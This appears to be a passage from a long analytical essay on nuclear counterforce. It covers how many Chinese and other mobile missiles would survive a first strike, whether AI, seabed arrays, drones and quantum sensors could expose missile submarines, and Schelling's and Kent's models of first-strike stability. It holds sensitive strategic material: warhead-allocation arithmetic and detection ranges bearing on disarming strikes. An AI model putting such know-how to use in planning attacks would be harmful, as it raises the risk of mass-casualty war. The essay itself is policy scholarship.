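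In their reply, Lieber and Press pointed out that hardened shelters also protect command posts, aircraft and mobile missiles in garrison, all of which a first strike would target. They agreed that countermeasures can work but said that rich countries could afford them more easily. They also argued that a launcher crew's job has become much harder. A few decades ago, an enemy could hardly watch large areas deep inside another country, but now a crew must time its moves to avoid radar satellites and look out for hidden sensors.

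Carr and MacDonald's point about silos is weaker than it was in 2018, because China has since dug hundreds of them. Their point about sensors is stronger, mainly because of MacDonald's later work. Three years after the letter, MacDonald found in his thesis that cheap countermeasures would probably defeat radar satellites. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 talk at Stanford, he extended the argument to several kinds of sensor working together. He said that other researchers implicitly assume crews operate their launchers badly. He argued that crews could easily survive today by changing how they operate, and that new equipment could protect them into the near future.

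This answers one of Long and Green's objections, that Li had tested only radar satellites. MacDonald seems to have the stronger argument when the force is well trained and the country is large. But careful driving does not help if the enemy can read the crew's messages, and crews that seldom practise may not drive carefully.

Other critics said that Lieber and Press had failed to show that submarines were in danger. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, wrote that under the known laws of physics, no improvement in sensors could stop submarines from retaliating. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that this history doesn't show that American submarines are vulnerable. Their vulnerability depends on how far away an enemy could hear them,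 which Lieber and Press had not tried to estimate.

In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel worried more about the effect of Lieber and Press's argument than about their calculations. He feared that advertising the vulnerability of Russia and China would encourage the most pessimistic planners in both countries and make a false alarm more believable. He recalled that Lieber and Press had written in 2006 that Russia could no longer count on its nuclear deterrent surviving. Several experts published rebuttals, and he thought Blair and Chen's *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) was the most thorough. A decade later Lieber and Press wrote more cautiously of a trend, perhaps because Russia was by then keeping more of its mobile missiles in the field.

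In their reply to the letters, Lieber and Press did not address von Hippel's comments, but they agreed with Saperstein that counterforce weapons might cause dangerous arms races. They defended the weapons by arguing that the United States will develop better sensors and more precise missiles for conventional war anyway, and that these would be extremely valuable if a country such as North Korea began to use nuclear weapons. Neither point removes von Hippel's worry, because Russia and China have the same reason to fear these weapons whatever the United States built them for.

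### How many Chinese missiles would survive?

According to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025), China had about two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and about eight dozen by 2021. That year, researchers found hundreds of new silos under construction.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) estimated China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. His simplified exchange model starts with China's missiles and subtracts those an attacker would destroy. In a crisis, the mobile missiles go to underground sites away from their garrisons, and the attacker has several chances to detect them. If the attacker had three independent chances of 30 percent each, for example, about a third of the launchers would escape detection (0.7^3).

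Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three years. He concludes that China needs very little certainty to consider its deterrent effective. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he called this approach "first strike uncertainty". Under it, China doesn't have to be sure that its missiles would survive, as long as the attacker can't be confident of destroying them all. There is some historical support for this view. Ludvik points out that great powers considered disarming small nuclear states in several crises but have never done it, partly because they feared the conventional war that might follow.

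*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the nuclear network of the think tank CSIS, applies Wu's model to 2025 and 2035. An American attack today would probably destroy every Chinese silo. In 2035, at most two or three silo missiles would survive. Mobile launchers would be very vulnerable to a surprise attack unless China changes how it disperses them. If they were already on high alert, an attack in the 2030s could leave at most 22 of them, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

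These numbers are very small for a country that, according to War on the Rocks, may have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. The numbers depend heavily on several assumptions.

The most important assumption about the silos is that China doesn't fire before the American warheads arrive. CSIS thinks China would need a better warning system to fire that early, since it has only three early-warning satellites. If China learned to launch on warning, hundreds of its missiles could already be in flight when the American warheads arrived, instead of only two or three surviving the strike. CSIS is also unclear about how many silo missiles would carry warheads in 2035. The text describes fully armed silo fields, but the note under the chart assumes only half the missiles would have warheads attached in peacetime.

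The results for mobile launchers depend mainly on the probability of detecting each one. CSIS derived these probabilities from Wu's 2020 study and assumed that American sensors would keep improving. The real probabilities could be higher, because the United States has launched many satellites since 2020, or lower, because China can also get better at hiding its launchers. CSIS also assumed that every current or planned brigade would have all its launchers by 2035, which favours China. It assumed too that Beijing would remain cautious about how reliable its warheads are, which reduces the count.

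The underground sites are harder to destroy than CSIS implies when it notes that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. In 2026 American and Israeli aircraft hit most of the entrances to Iran's missile tunnels, but Iran reopened them within hours.

The supply of warheads also limits a first strike. Aiming two at each of China's 343 silos would take 686. If the United States kept half of its roughly 1,670 deployed long-range warheads in reserve against Russia, as CSIS assumes, it would have about 150 left after targeting the silos. Li estimates that covering the roads a mobile launcher could reach in 14 minutes would take eight to 16 warheads. The remaining 150 would cover only nine to 18 of China's 132 long-range mobile launchers, leaving none for its command posts. The United States could bring more warheads out of storage, but this would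 take time and China might notice. CSIS also concludes that an attack would use too many warheads, and that American cruise missiles can't reach the silo fields deep inside China.

If the attack worked as well as the model suggests, China would still have 30 warheads, each nearly 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. CSIS notes that supporters of better missile defences think future systems should be able to stop a retaliatory attack of this size. Present systems probably couldn't. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired two interceptors at each of 14 warheads and one at each of the other 16, about ten warheads would get through.

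### Why 99 percent may not be enough

An attacker with a high chance of destroying each launcher can still fail to destroy the whole force. Suppose Southland has 100 mobile launchers and Northland has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average ten will survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000 (0.9^100). If Northland's chance against each launcher is 99 percent, one will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 37 percent. Northland would need a chance of about 99.9 percent against each launcher to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all.

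These percentages cover the whole kill chain, from finding the launcher to checking whether it was destroyed. If the chain has six independent steps, each must succeed about 99.8 percent of the time for the whole chain to succeed 99 percent of the time.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because launchers share roads, tunnels, codes and commanders. Suppose Northland has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher it knows how to look for, but a 5 percent chance that its maps are missing a tunnel with 20 launchers inside. The average number of survivors rises only from one to two. But there is now a one in 20 chance that at least 20 launchers survive, which would be practically impossible if the outcomes were independent.

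| Northland's chance against each of 100 launchers | Average survivors | Chance of destroying all | Chance that 20 or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.2% |
| 99%, independent | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99%, with a 5% chance of an unknown tunnel holding 20 | 2 | 35% | 5% |
| 99%, all depending on one broken code | 1 | 99% | 1% |

In the last row, Northland has broken Southland's radio code and can read every launcher's position. There is a 1 percent chance that Southland changed the code that morning, in which case every launcher survives. The average is one survivor, as with independent outcomes, but Northland is very likely to destroy every launcher. Shared weaknesses can therefore help the attacker as well as the defender, and the average number of survivors doesn't show how likely Northland is to succeed completely.

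China has examples of both. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the country had built 5,000 kilometres of tunnels for its missiles, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. In Liu's report for the South China Morning Post, the former Chinese colonel Wang Xiangsui cited the tunnels as one reason China could survive a first strike. Even if the length is exaggerated, no American planner could be certain of knowing every entrance. But a surprise attack that destroyed China's stored warheads would make many launchers useless without the attacker having to find them.

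Northland has no good way to measure these risks beforehand. The analysts who tell their president that the chance of success is 99 percent don't know about the tunnel. More satellite passes may make them more confident about the known launchers without revealing any hidden ones.

### Which countries are most exposed?

The next table applies the same arithmetic to Kristensen and Korda's counts of mobile launchers, leaving out silos, submarines and aircraft.

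| State | Mobile launchers | Average survivors if each has a 95% chance of destruction | Chance of destroying all at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 230 | 11 or 12 | 10% |
| Russia | 198 | 10 | 14% |
| Pakistan | 126 | 6 | 28% |
| India | 88 | 4 | 41% |

How hard each launcher is to find matters more than how many there are. Finding 95 percent of the launchers would be an astonishing result against Russia, but perhaps not against a country whose launchers were all in their garrisons.

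Russia is the hardest country to disarm. It has huge forests, strong air defences and a large share of its launchers on trucks, and von Hippel noted in 2017 that it was keeping more of these launchers in the field. It also has silo missiles that it can fire within minutes during a crisis, an ability the Soviet Union developed in the 1960s. An attacker would therefore have to hit the silos and the trucks at nearly the same moment.

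China has similar advantages of size, and its tunnels may be better, but in peacetime it keeps its launchers in known garrisons and its warheads in storage. It is much more vulnerable to a surprise attack than to one in a crisis, when it would have had time to disperse both. Long and Green suggested that stealthy drones might reach central China from Afghanistan by way of northern Pakistan, but this became harder when American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

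North Korea is the most exposed to a US first strike. Drones might be able to watch all its roads, and years of surveillance have presumably revealed many of its bases. Bracken wrote in 2020 that North Korea and Pakistan were slow to appreciate how much better tracking threatened their small forces. But North Korea has hundreds of mobile launchers and only about 60 warheads. Unless an attacker knows which launchers carry the warheads, it has to hunt for every launcher. With 200 launchers and a 95 percent chance of destroying each, ten would survive on average, though some would carry conventional missiles.

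Pakistan's exposure depends on the attacker. The United States could probably watch Pakistan's launchers fairly well, since Pakistani air defences failed to detect the RQ-170 drone. India is a much more likely enemy, but it has far fewer satellites than the United States and no known equivalent of that drone. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its launchers, so an attacker that knew the storage sites might not need to find the launchers.

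Public evidence is weakest for India. India has the fewest mobile launchers of the four countries in the table, and its most powerful rival, China, has both advanced sensors and many accurate missiles. According to Bracken, though, in 2020 China's work on tracking mobile targets was aimed mainly at ships and aircraft. In the models by Lieber and Press, Wu, and CSIS, the attacker is either the United States or the Soviet Union, so they are little help in judging what China could do to India or India to Pakistan.

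## Could AI make missile submarines detectable?

AI will probably make noisy submarines easier to find, especially near an enemy's sensors. Quiet submarines in the open ocean should stay hidden for at least another decade or two, unless AI also greatly speeds up invention and weapons production. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that destroyed every silo and truck but missed one submarine could still end in disaster for the attacker.

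### Why the ocean hides submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which works even against a silent target. But *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it has time to leave.

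Sonar's range depends heavily on the water. Temperature, depth and the seabed bend or weaken sound, and noise from ships and waves masks it. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick says such differences can matter more than decades of work to make submarines quieter.

He collected the ranges below. The ranges for listening arrays come from a Chinese navy study of how well American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap near Okinawa that leads to the Pacific.

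| Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Large listening array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Listening array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Active sonar in the Yellow Sea | About 3.5–5 km | Not given separately |
| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km | Same |
| Electric field sensor | Tens of metres | Same |

Methods that don't use sound have short ranges. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive, which will also pick up more magnetic noise. A contractor created a machine-learning tool called MAGNETO to help the US Navy separate submarines from this noise, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. One of the tool's developers said that the use of magnetic sensors had declined because separating the two was so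 difficult.

The area to search is enormous. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, searching 3 million square kilometres of sea for five missile submarines. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects any target within 10 kilometres, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Together they need about 63 days to cover the area once, but a moving target can slip into water they have already searched. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/63). That chance reaches 95 percent after about six months, when the chance of having found all five is still only 77 percent (0.95^5).

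These assumptions favour the hunters, who get no false alarms and know which fifth of the area each target is in. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. At the same rate, ten hunters would need almost 14 months to cover 20 million square kilometres once.

### Which submarines are quiet?

British and French missile submarines are so quiet that in 2009 HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick thinks the American Ohio class is probably the quietest of all nuclear submarines, and the US Navy plans to replace it with the even less detectable Columbia class. Russia's new Borei class may be nearly as quiet. US naval intelligence judged it only slightly noisier than the attack submarine Severodvinsk, which an American general described in 2021 as "very quiet, nearly on a par with ours".

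China's Type 094 is noisier, though nobody outside the navies knows by how much. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated it easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as noisy as the American Los Angeles class. Some Chinese sources claimed it was already as quiet as the Los Angeles class. China has since built a quieter version, the 094A. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were "not so loud" that the navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

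China is also learning to make better submarines. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* describes the country's newer attack submarines. The latest probably has machinery mounted on air-cushioned rafts and a quieter form of propulsion. China could use the same methods in its missile submarines.

Until then, China makes up for the noise by keeping its missile submarines near home. Russia does the same, partly because American allies can watch the routes to the open ocean. The defender can fill such a protected area, called a bastion, with ships, aircraft, mines and sensors, but these forces are then unavailable elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that China needs substantial conventional forces to defend a bastion, and that its neighbours could see them as a bid to dominate the region.

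A Type 094 may be dangerous to approach even if it is easy to hear, because China will also be hunting for any American attack submarine that follows it into a bastion. If China's sensors are twice as likely to detect the American submarine on any given day as the American submarine is to detect its target, China will make the first detection two times out of three. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that China's seabed systems could make Western naval operations in the area harder over time.

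### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States often knew where Soviet missile submarines were. They were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. American attack submarines could detect them there or outside their ports and then follow them. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Jeremiah believed the US Navy could have done serious damage to the Soviet force at short notice in almost any circumstances.

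Winter-Levy is more cautious. Drawing on research by Long and Green, he says the United States was better at this than most people realize, but never good enough to carry out a disarming first strike. Both accounts can be true, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. Jeremiah was also recalling an ability his navy never had to use in war.

The Americans could follow Soviet submarines because their own were much quieter and at least as fast. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to keep changing position to locate the target. If it can't do this without making more noise, it will probably lose the target or give itself away. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The American attack submarine fleet has also shrunk, from 96 in 1985 to about 50 in 2022.

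The Soviet Union could not trail Western missile submarines in the same way. The CIA judged in 1972 that Soviet leaders probably saw such trailing as "risky and unworkable", partly because Western navies searched behind their own submarines for followers, a practice they called delousing.

### What could AI, seabed sensors and drones add?

Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at RUSI, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have plenty of good sensors but more data than people can sort. Software can help sort it. Pumps and propellers make faint, regular sounds, and a program trained on enough recordings could learn to pick them out from the noise of waves and passing ships.

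Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But he limits this conclusion to forces that can survive today, which may not include China's.

Better software can't recover a sound that never reached the sensor. Listening for longer helps, but the ocean scrambles sound over time and distance. Greater sensitivity produces more false alarms, which a tracking program may join into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI can help by rejecting more false alarms, but if too many remain, the searching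 navy needs better sensors or more of them.

Seabed arrays have the longest range, don't run out of power if a cable connects them to shore, and are well suited to straits. In the open ocean, an array with a detection range of 30 kilometres in every direction would cover about 2,800 square kilometres, so covering 20 million square kilometres would take about 7,000 arrays. Detecting the quietest submarines would take many more. An enemy can also cut the cables or jam the arrays with noise.

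Underwater drones could go where there are no cables, but they soon run out of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Diesel engines would let a drone operate for longer but make too much noise. A small, quiet nuclear reactor would make the drone almost as expensive as a submarine.

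Drones could instead take turns following a submarine, but the next drone would have to be close enough to receive a signal to take over. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carries that far would probably also alert the submarine. With a quieter signal that carries 5 kilometres, the drones would have to be half as far apart in each direction, so about 400,000 would be needed.

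All these technologies are easier to use near a country's own coast. Russia is developing Surrogat, a drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for at least the next 20 years.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

The most dramatic recent claim comes from a Chinese study of an AI system for hunting submarines, which Chen reported on in 2025 in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The system is meant to combine data from many sensors and adapt as the target tries to escape. According to DW, the team aims to build this network but has not done so. Asia Times cites Kaushal and his RUSI colleague Edward Black, who noted that achieving the 5 percent figure would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably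 a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

Even if each submarine has only a 5 percent chance of surviving, that is too high for a first strike. If the chances are independent, at least one of ten submarines would survive about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

Sensors have made the ocean nearly transparent on a small scale. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA once layered several sensors over an area of water about 25 miles off the coast and could see everything down to the seabed. The witness added that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

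Forecasts differ widely. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s as AI links more sensors together. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, examined the same question for the Australian National University. The university's expert panel concluded in 2020 that the oceans were "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, according to a passage quoted on the blog page *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines* (2017). The same passage quotes an American nuclear policy review that found no known, credible threat to US missile submarines in the near term. The panel's and the review's conclusions may be compatible, since the review's finding did not extend to the 2050s.

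### Quantum sensors and faster research

Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, but in *The Standstill Conundrum* she says quantum sensing made her wonder whether it might happen by the 2040s. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms to measure very small changes in, for example, a magnetic field. She expects the major nuclear powers to keep up with one another and lose their hiding places at about the same time, which she calls "transparency parity". She thinks this might even be stable, since any extra missile would be vulnerable as soon as a state deployed it, but she worries about one side achieving transparency first.

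Later research gives her warning only limited support. In a doctoral dissertation, Rand (2025) estimated that quantum sensing would bring evolutionary rather than revolutionary gains in submarine detection over ten years. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* says most prototypes are too fragile for combat. Neither finding rules out a breakthrough in the 2040s.

AI could bring such a breakthrough forward by speeding up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress, producing sensors otherwise expected around 2130. That is 50 years after the planned retirement of the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines, which by 2040 would not yet have made its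 first deployment.

Pruet and colleagues don't predict whether or when AI will make missile submarines detectable, but they suggest one way it could begin. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors but need to be kept very cold. If AI discovered one that worked at higher temperatures, navies could use such sensors much more widely. When they wrote in February 2026, AI was showing promise in this search but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

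If a new magnetic sensor were 1,000 times as sensitive, its range would grow only tenfold, from 1 kilometre to 10, because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance. On a slow attack submarine, the sensor would only match the range in Stefanick's example. But ten aircraft carrying it at 400 kilometres an hour could sweep 3 million square kilometres in less than two days. That would matter a great deal, although the aircraft would still have to survive the air defences over a bastion and tell submarines from decoys and magnetic noise. The noise may limit the sensor's range long before its sensitivity does.

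Faster research would also help navies hide submarines, but perhaps not as much as it would help others find them. A navy can add decoys and new software to an old submarine, but it can't make a 170-metre steel hull much smaller. Making a submarine quieter also helps less once it is already hard to hear above the background noise. The Columbia argument is therefore more convincing for a new kind of sensor than for better sonar.

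### Could a large lead in AI be enough?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even a large lead would probably not be enough for the attacker, because it would have to find every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment while the defender used decoys, jamming and new tactics to stop it. Suppose the United States had a 77 percent chance of destroying all of Russia's submarines at sea and a 99 percent chance of destroying each mobile launcher, which would give it a 14 percent chance of destroying all the launchers. If success against the submarines and success against the launchers were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be about 11 percent.

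Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers that the cost of countering missile submarines has protected them more than the physical limits on detection have. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford large networks of satellites to find submarines, drones to follow them and interceptors to stop any missiles that survived an attack. A state without such AI would still pay today's prices for its countermeasures.

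Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, sales and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require AI to remove most of the cost of production. Some of that reduction is plausible, because production includes engineering work and overpriced parts. His example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

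Lower prices also don't solve every technical problem. Pimpale relies on radar satellites to detect the surface wakes of submarines, and on satellites with lidar, which uses laser pulses, to detect submarines down to 200 metres. Stefanick cites Chinese research showing that the chance of detecting a wake drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Lidar can't penetrate cloud, which covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Cheaper drones would make a fleet of 100,000 more affordable, but the submarines could still hear them signalling.

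Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, the attacker may have a real chance for a time. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, though they expect testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow a government down. Pimpale thinks AI will speed up building the equipment as well as inventing it. But he doesn't assume better robots, so people would still have to assemble and launch much of it.

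The defender's response also depends on whether it can see its opponent's detection improving. Thousands of new satellites or drones would be hard to miss, and Winter-Levy thinks they would give other states time to react. But a navy could install better software on its existing arrays and start following submarines it used to lose, without the defender noticing. The gain would be largest where the arrays already are, which puts Russian and Chinese submarines leaving their bastions at more risk than American ones in mid-ocean.

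Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, but a navy can practise the tracking it would require, as the US Navy did for years by following Soviet submarines. Submarines are also few and visible to satellites in port, so an attacker could work out how many were at sea and how many it had failed to find, which it could not do with launchers hidden in an unknown tunnel. Britain is especially exposed to a secret improvement in tracking because it normally keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy following that submarine would know it had found them all.

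## When does a vulnerable arsenal give a state reason to strike first?

A state has a reason to strike first if it thinks an enemy attack is likely and expects to suffer much less by going first. A vulnerable enemy arsenal makes it easier to expect less damage, because fewer weapons would survive to hit back. Even then, a nuclear war would almost always be worse than peace. The danger of a first strike arises when leaders stop believing that peace is possible and instead compare a war they start with a war the enemy starts.

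### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a man takes his gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may expect the man to shoot, or suspect that the man expects the burglar to shoot, so either could fire in self-defence at someone who meant no harm.

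Schelling wanted to know whether such fears multiply when both sides think clearly, and he first tried combining them in a series. Northland starts with the chance P1 that Southland simply wants to attack, then adds the chance P2 that Southland thinks Northland wants to attack, the chance P3 that Southland thinks Northland thinks Southland wants to attack, and so on. The overall chance of a Southland attack is 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)…. If each term is 10 percent, the overall chance is 10 percent with one term, 19 with two, 27 with three and 34 with four. Schelling was dissatisfied because each term is a separate guess, and the theory gives no way to derive the next one.

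He then built a game in which each side knows the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. To each side, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. If both have a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, a policy of holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If both have an 80 percent chance, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

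In Schelling's model, war becomes certain once either side's risk of attacking irrationally exceeds 50 percent, or more generally 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. The other side then attacks to protect itself, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too. Below that threshold, the two sides' fears add nothing to the original risk of an irrational attack. Schelling therefore found no gradual spiral of fear between rational players who know each other's risks.

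Schelling described two ways that each side's fear could increase the other's. In the first, an armed homeowner confronts an armed burglar whose hand is shaking. The shaking frightens the homeowner and makes him more likely to shoot, and the burglar can see that. The second involves an imperfect warning system, which may miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A frightened government will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its opponent then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger.

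### How likely must an attack be?

A simpler calculation shows why the vulnerability of the arsenals matters. Let C1 be the harm Northland expects to suffer if it strikes first, C2 the harm it expects to suffer if Southland does, and p Northland's estimate of the chance that Southland will strike. If Northland waits, its expected harm is p × C2, assuming it suffers nothing if no attack comes. Striking first is less harmful to Northland when p × C2 > C1, or p > C1/C2.

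Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who later worked at RAND, describes the same comparison in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Analysts usually tested deterrence by asking whether a Soviet first strike would leave the Soviet Union worse off than the status quo. Kent was uneasy about this test because Soviet leaders in a crisis might instead compare striking first with waiting for an American strike.

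Suppose C2, the damage Northland would suffer if Southland struck first, is 100. If Southland's missiles are well hidden, most would survive a first strike by Northland, and C1, the damage from their retaliation, might be 95. Northland would then have to be more than 95 percent sure that Southland was going to attack before striking first made sense. If Northland's satellites and drones now find most of the launchers and C1 falls to 30, it needs to be only a little over 30 percent sure. The threshold falls even though Northland wants war no more than before and damage of 30 may still mean the loss of several cities.

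A lower threshold also makes suspicion more dangerous. Four of the 10 percent suspicions above would push Northland past a threshold of 30 percent, but passing a threshold of 95 percent would take 29.

Southland can make the same calculation. Suppose both sides have a threshold of 30 percent, and Northland puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent, so it decides to wait. Southland can't see that estimate and thinks there is an even chance that it exceeds 30 percent. Southland therefore puts the chance of a Northland attack at 50 percent, which gives it a reason to strike. Northland's estimate was reasonable until Southland started worrying about it, but now it is far too low. Schelling's players avoided this problem because they knew each other's risks. If both thresholds were 95 percent, Southland would have little reason to think Northland's estimate had reached that level, and the process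 would probably never start.

Pervasive sensing lowers C1 by exposing the enemy's launchers, but it can also lower p by showing that they are still in their garrisons. Schelling liked President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal because, if the United States was not planning a surprise attack, it was better off letting the Soviet Union see that. Satellites are less reassuring about a force that is always ready to fire, because a missile in a silo looks the same an hour before launch as on any other day.

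### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation sets the loss from peace at zero, but a government in a crisis may face a loss even without war. If Northland would lose 20 by backing down over the strait, its expected loss from waiting is p × C2 + (1 − p) × 20. The threshold for striking first becomes (C1 − 20)/(C2 − 20). It falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent when C1 is 30, but only from 95 percent to about 94 percent when C1 is 95. The prospect of a political defeat is therefore much more dangerous when a first strike looks effective.

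The formula also treats waiting as a final decision, but a government that waits can still negotiate, hide more of its missiles or strike later. Striking makes war certain and ends those options, which is a strong reason to wait, so the formula makes a first strike look somewhat more attractive than it is. It also ignores smaller uses of nuclear weapons, such as the few warning shots that Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to fire.

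Leaders may not calculate this way. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, considered leaders who strike out of desperation or because they believe war is inevitable. Schelling noted that a hurried decision can depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished. Leaders can only estimate p and C1, and frightened leaders may get both wrong in the same direction.

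### The first-strike stability index

Kent used "crisis instability" for everything that might make a crisis get out of hand, including stress and bad information. He left these human problems aside and measured what he could, the part that came from the forces themselves, which he called "first-strike instability." He and David Thaler, his colleague at RAND, published an index of it in *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

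The method has four steps. First, the analyst works out the best attack each side could make on the other's nuclear forces. The attack starts with the most rewarding targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and stops when further strikes would use too many warheads for what they destroy. Second, the analyst counts the weapons each side would have left to use against the other's people, industry, leaders and conventional forces.

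Third, the analyst estimates the damage those weapons would do. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 warheads would destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued but about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union did, because American people and industry were more concentrated. They defined each side's cost as the share of its own value destroyed, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that survived. If both lost 70 percent, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

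Finally, the analyst divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of being struck first, and multiplies the two results:

Index = (C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union)

Each ratio is the threshold from the simple model. The index is 1 when neither side would suffer less by going first, and 0 when at least one side could attack without suffering at all. In the table, C2 is 100 for both sides.

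| Northland's C1 | Southland's C1 | Northland strikes if p is above | Southland strikes if p is above | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 95 | 30% | 95% | 0.29 |
| 53 | 53 | 53% | 53% | 0.28 |
| 30 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

The two middle rows have almost the same index but describe different dangers. In one, Northland is strongly tempted to strike first and Southland hardly at all, while in the other both are moderately tempted. The index also leaves out p, so it doesn't measure how close either state is to war. Kent explains in his memoir that he used the index mainly to compare one set of forces with another, which seems right.

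Kent and his colleagues found that neither superpower of the late 1980s had much to gain by striking first. But Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) warned in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that simply cutting weapon numbers could make matters worse, because type and basing mattered more. A treaty that banned mobile missiles, for example, could remove many of the weapons most likely to survive. Secretly keeping extra missiles in breach of a treaty could even be stabilizing if each side knew that the other had some but not where they were, because neither could then destroy them.

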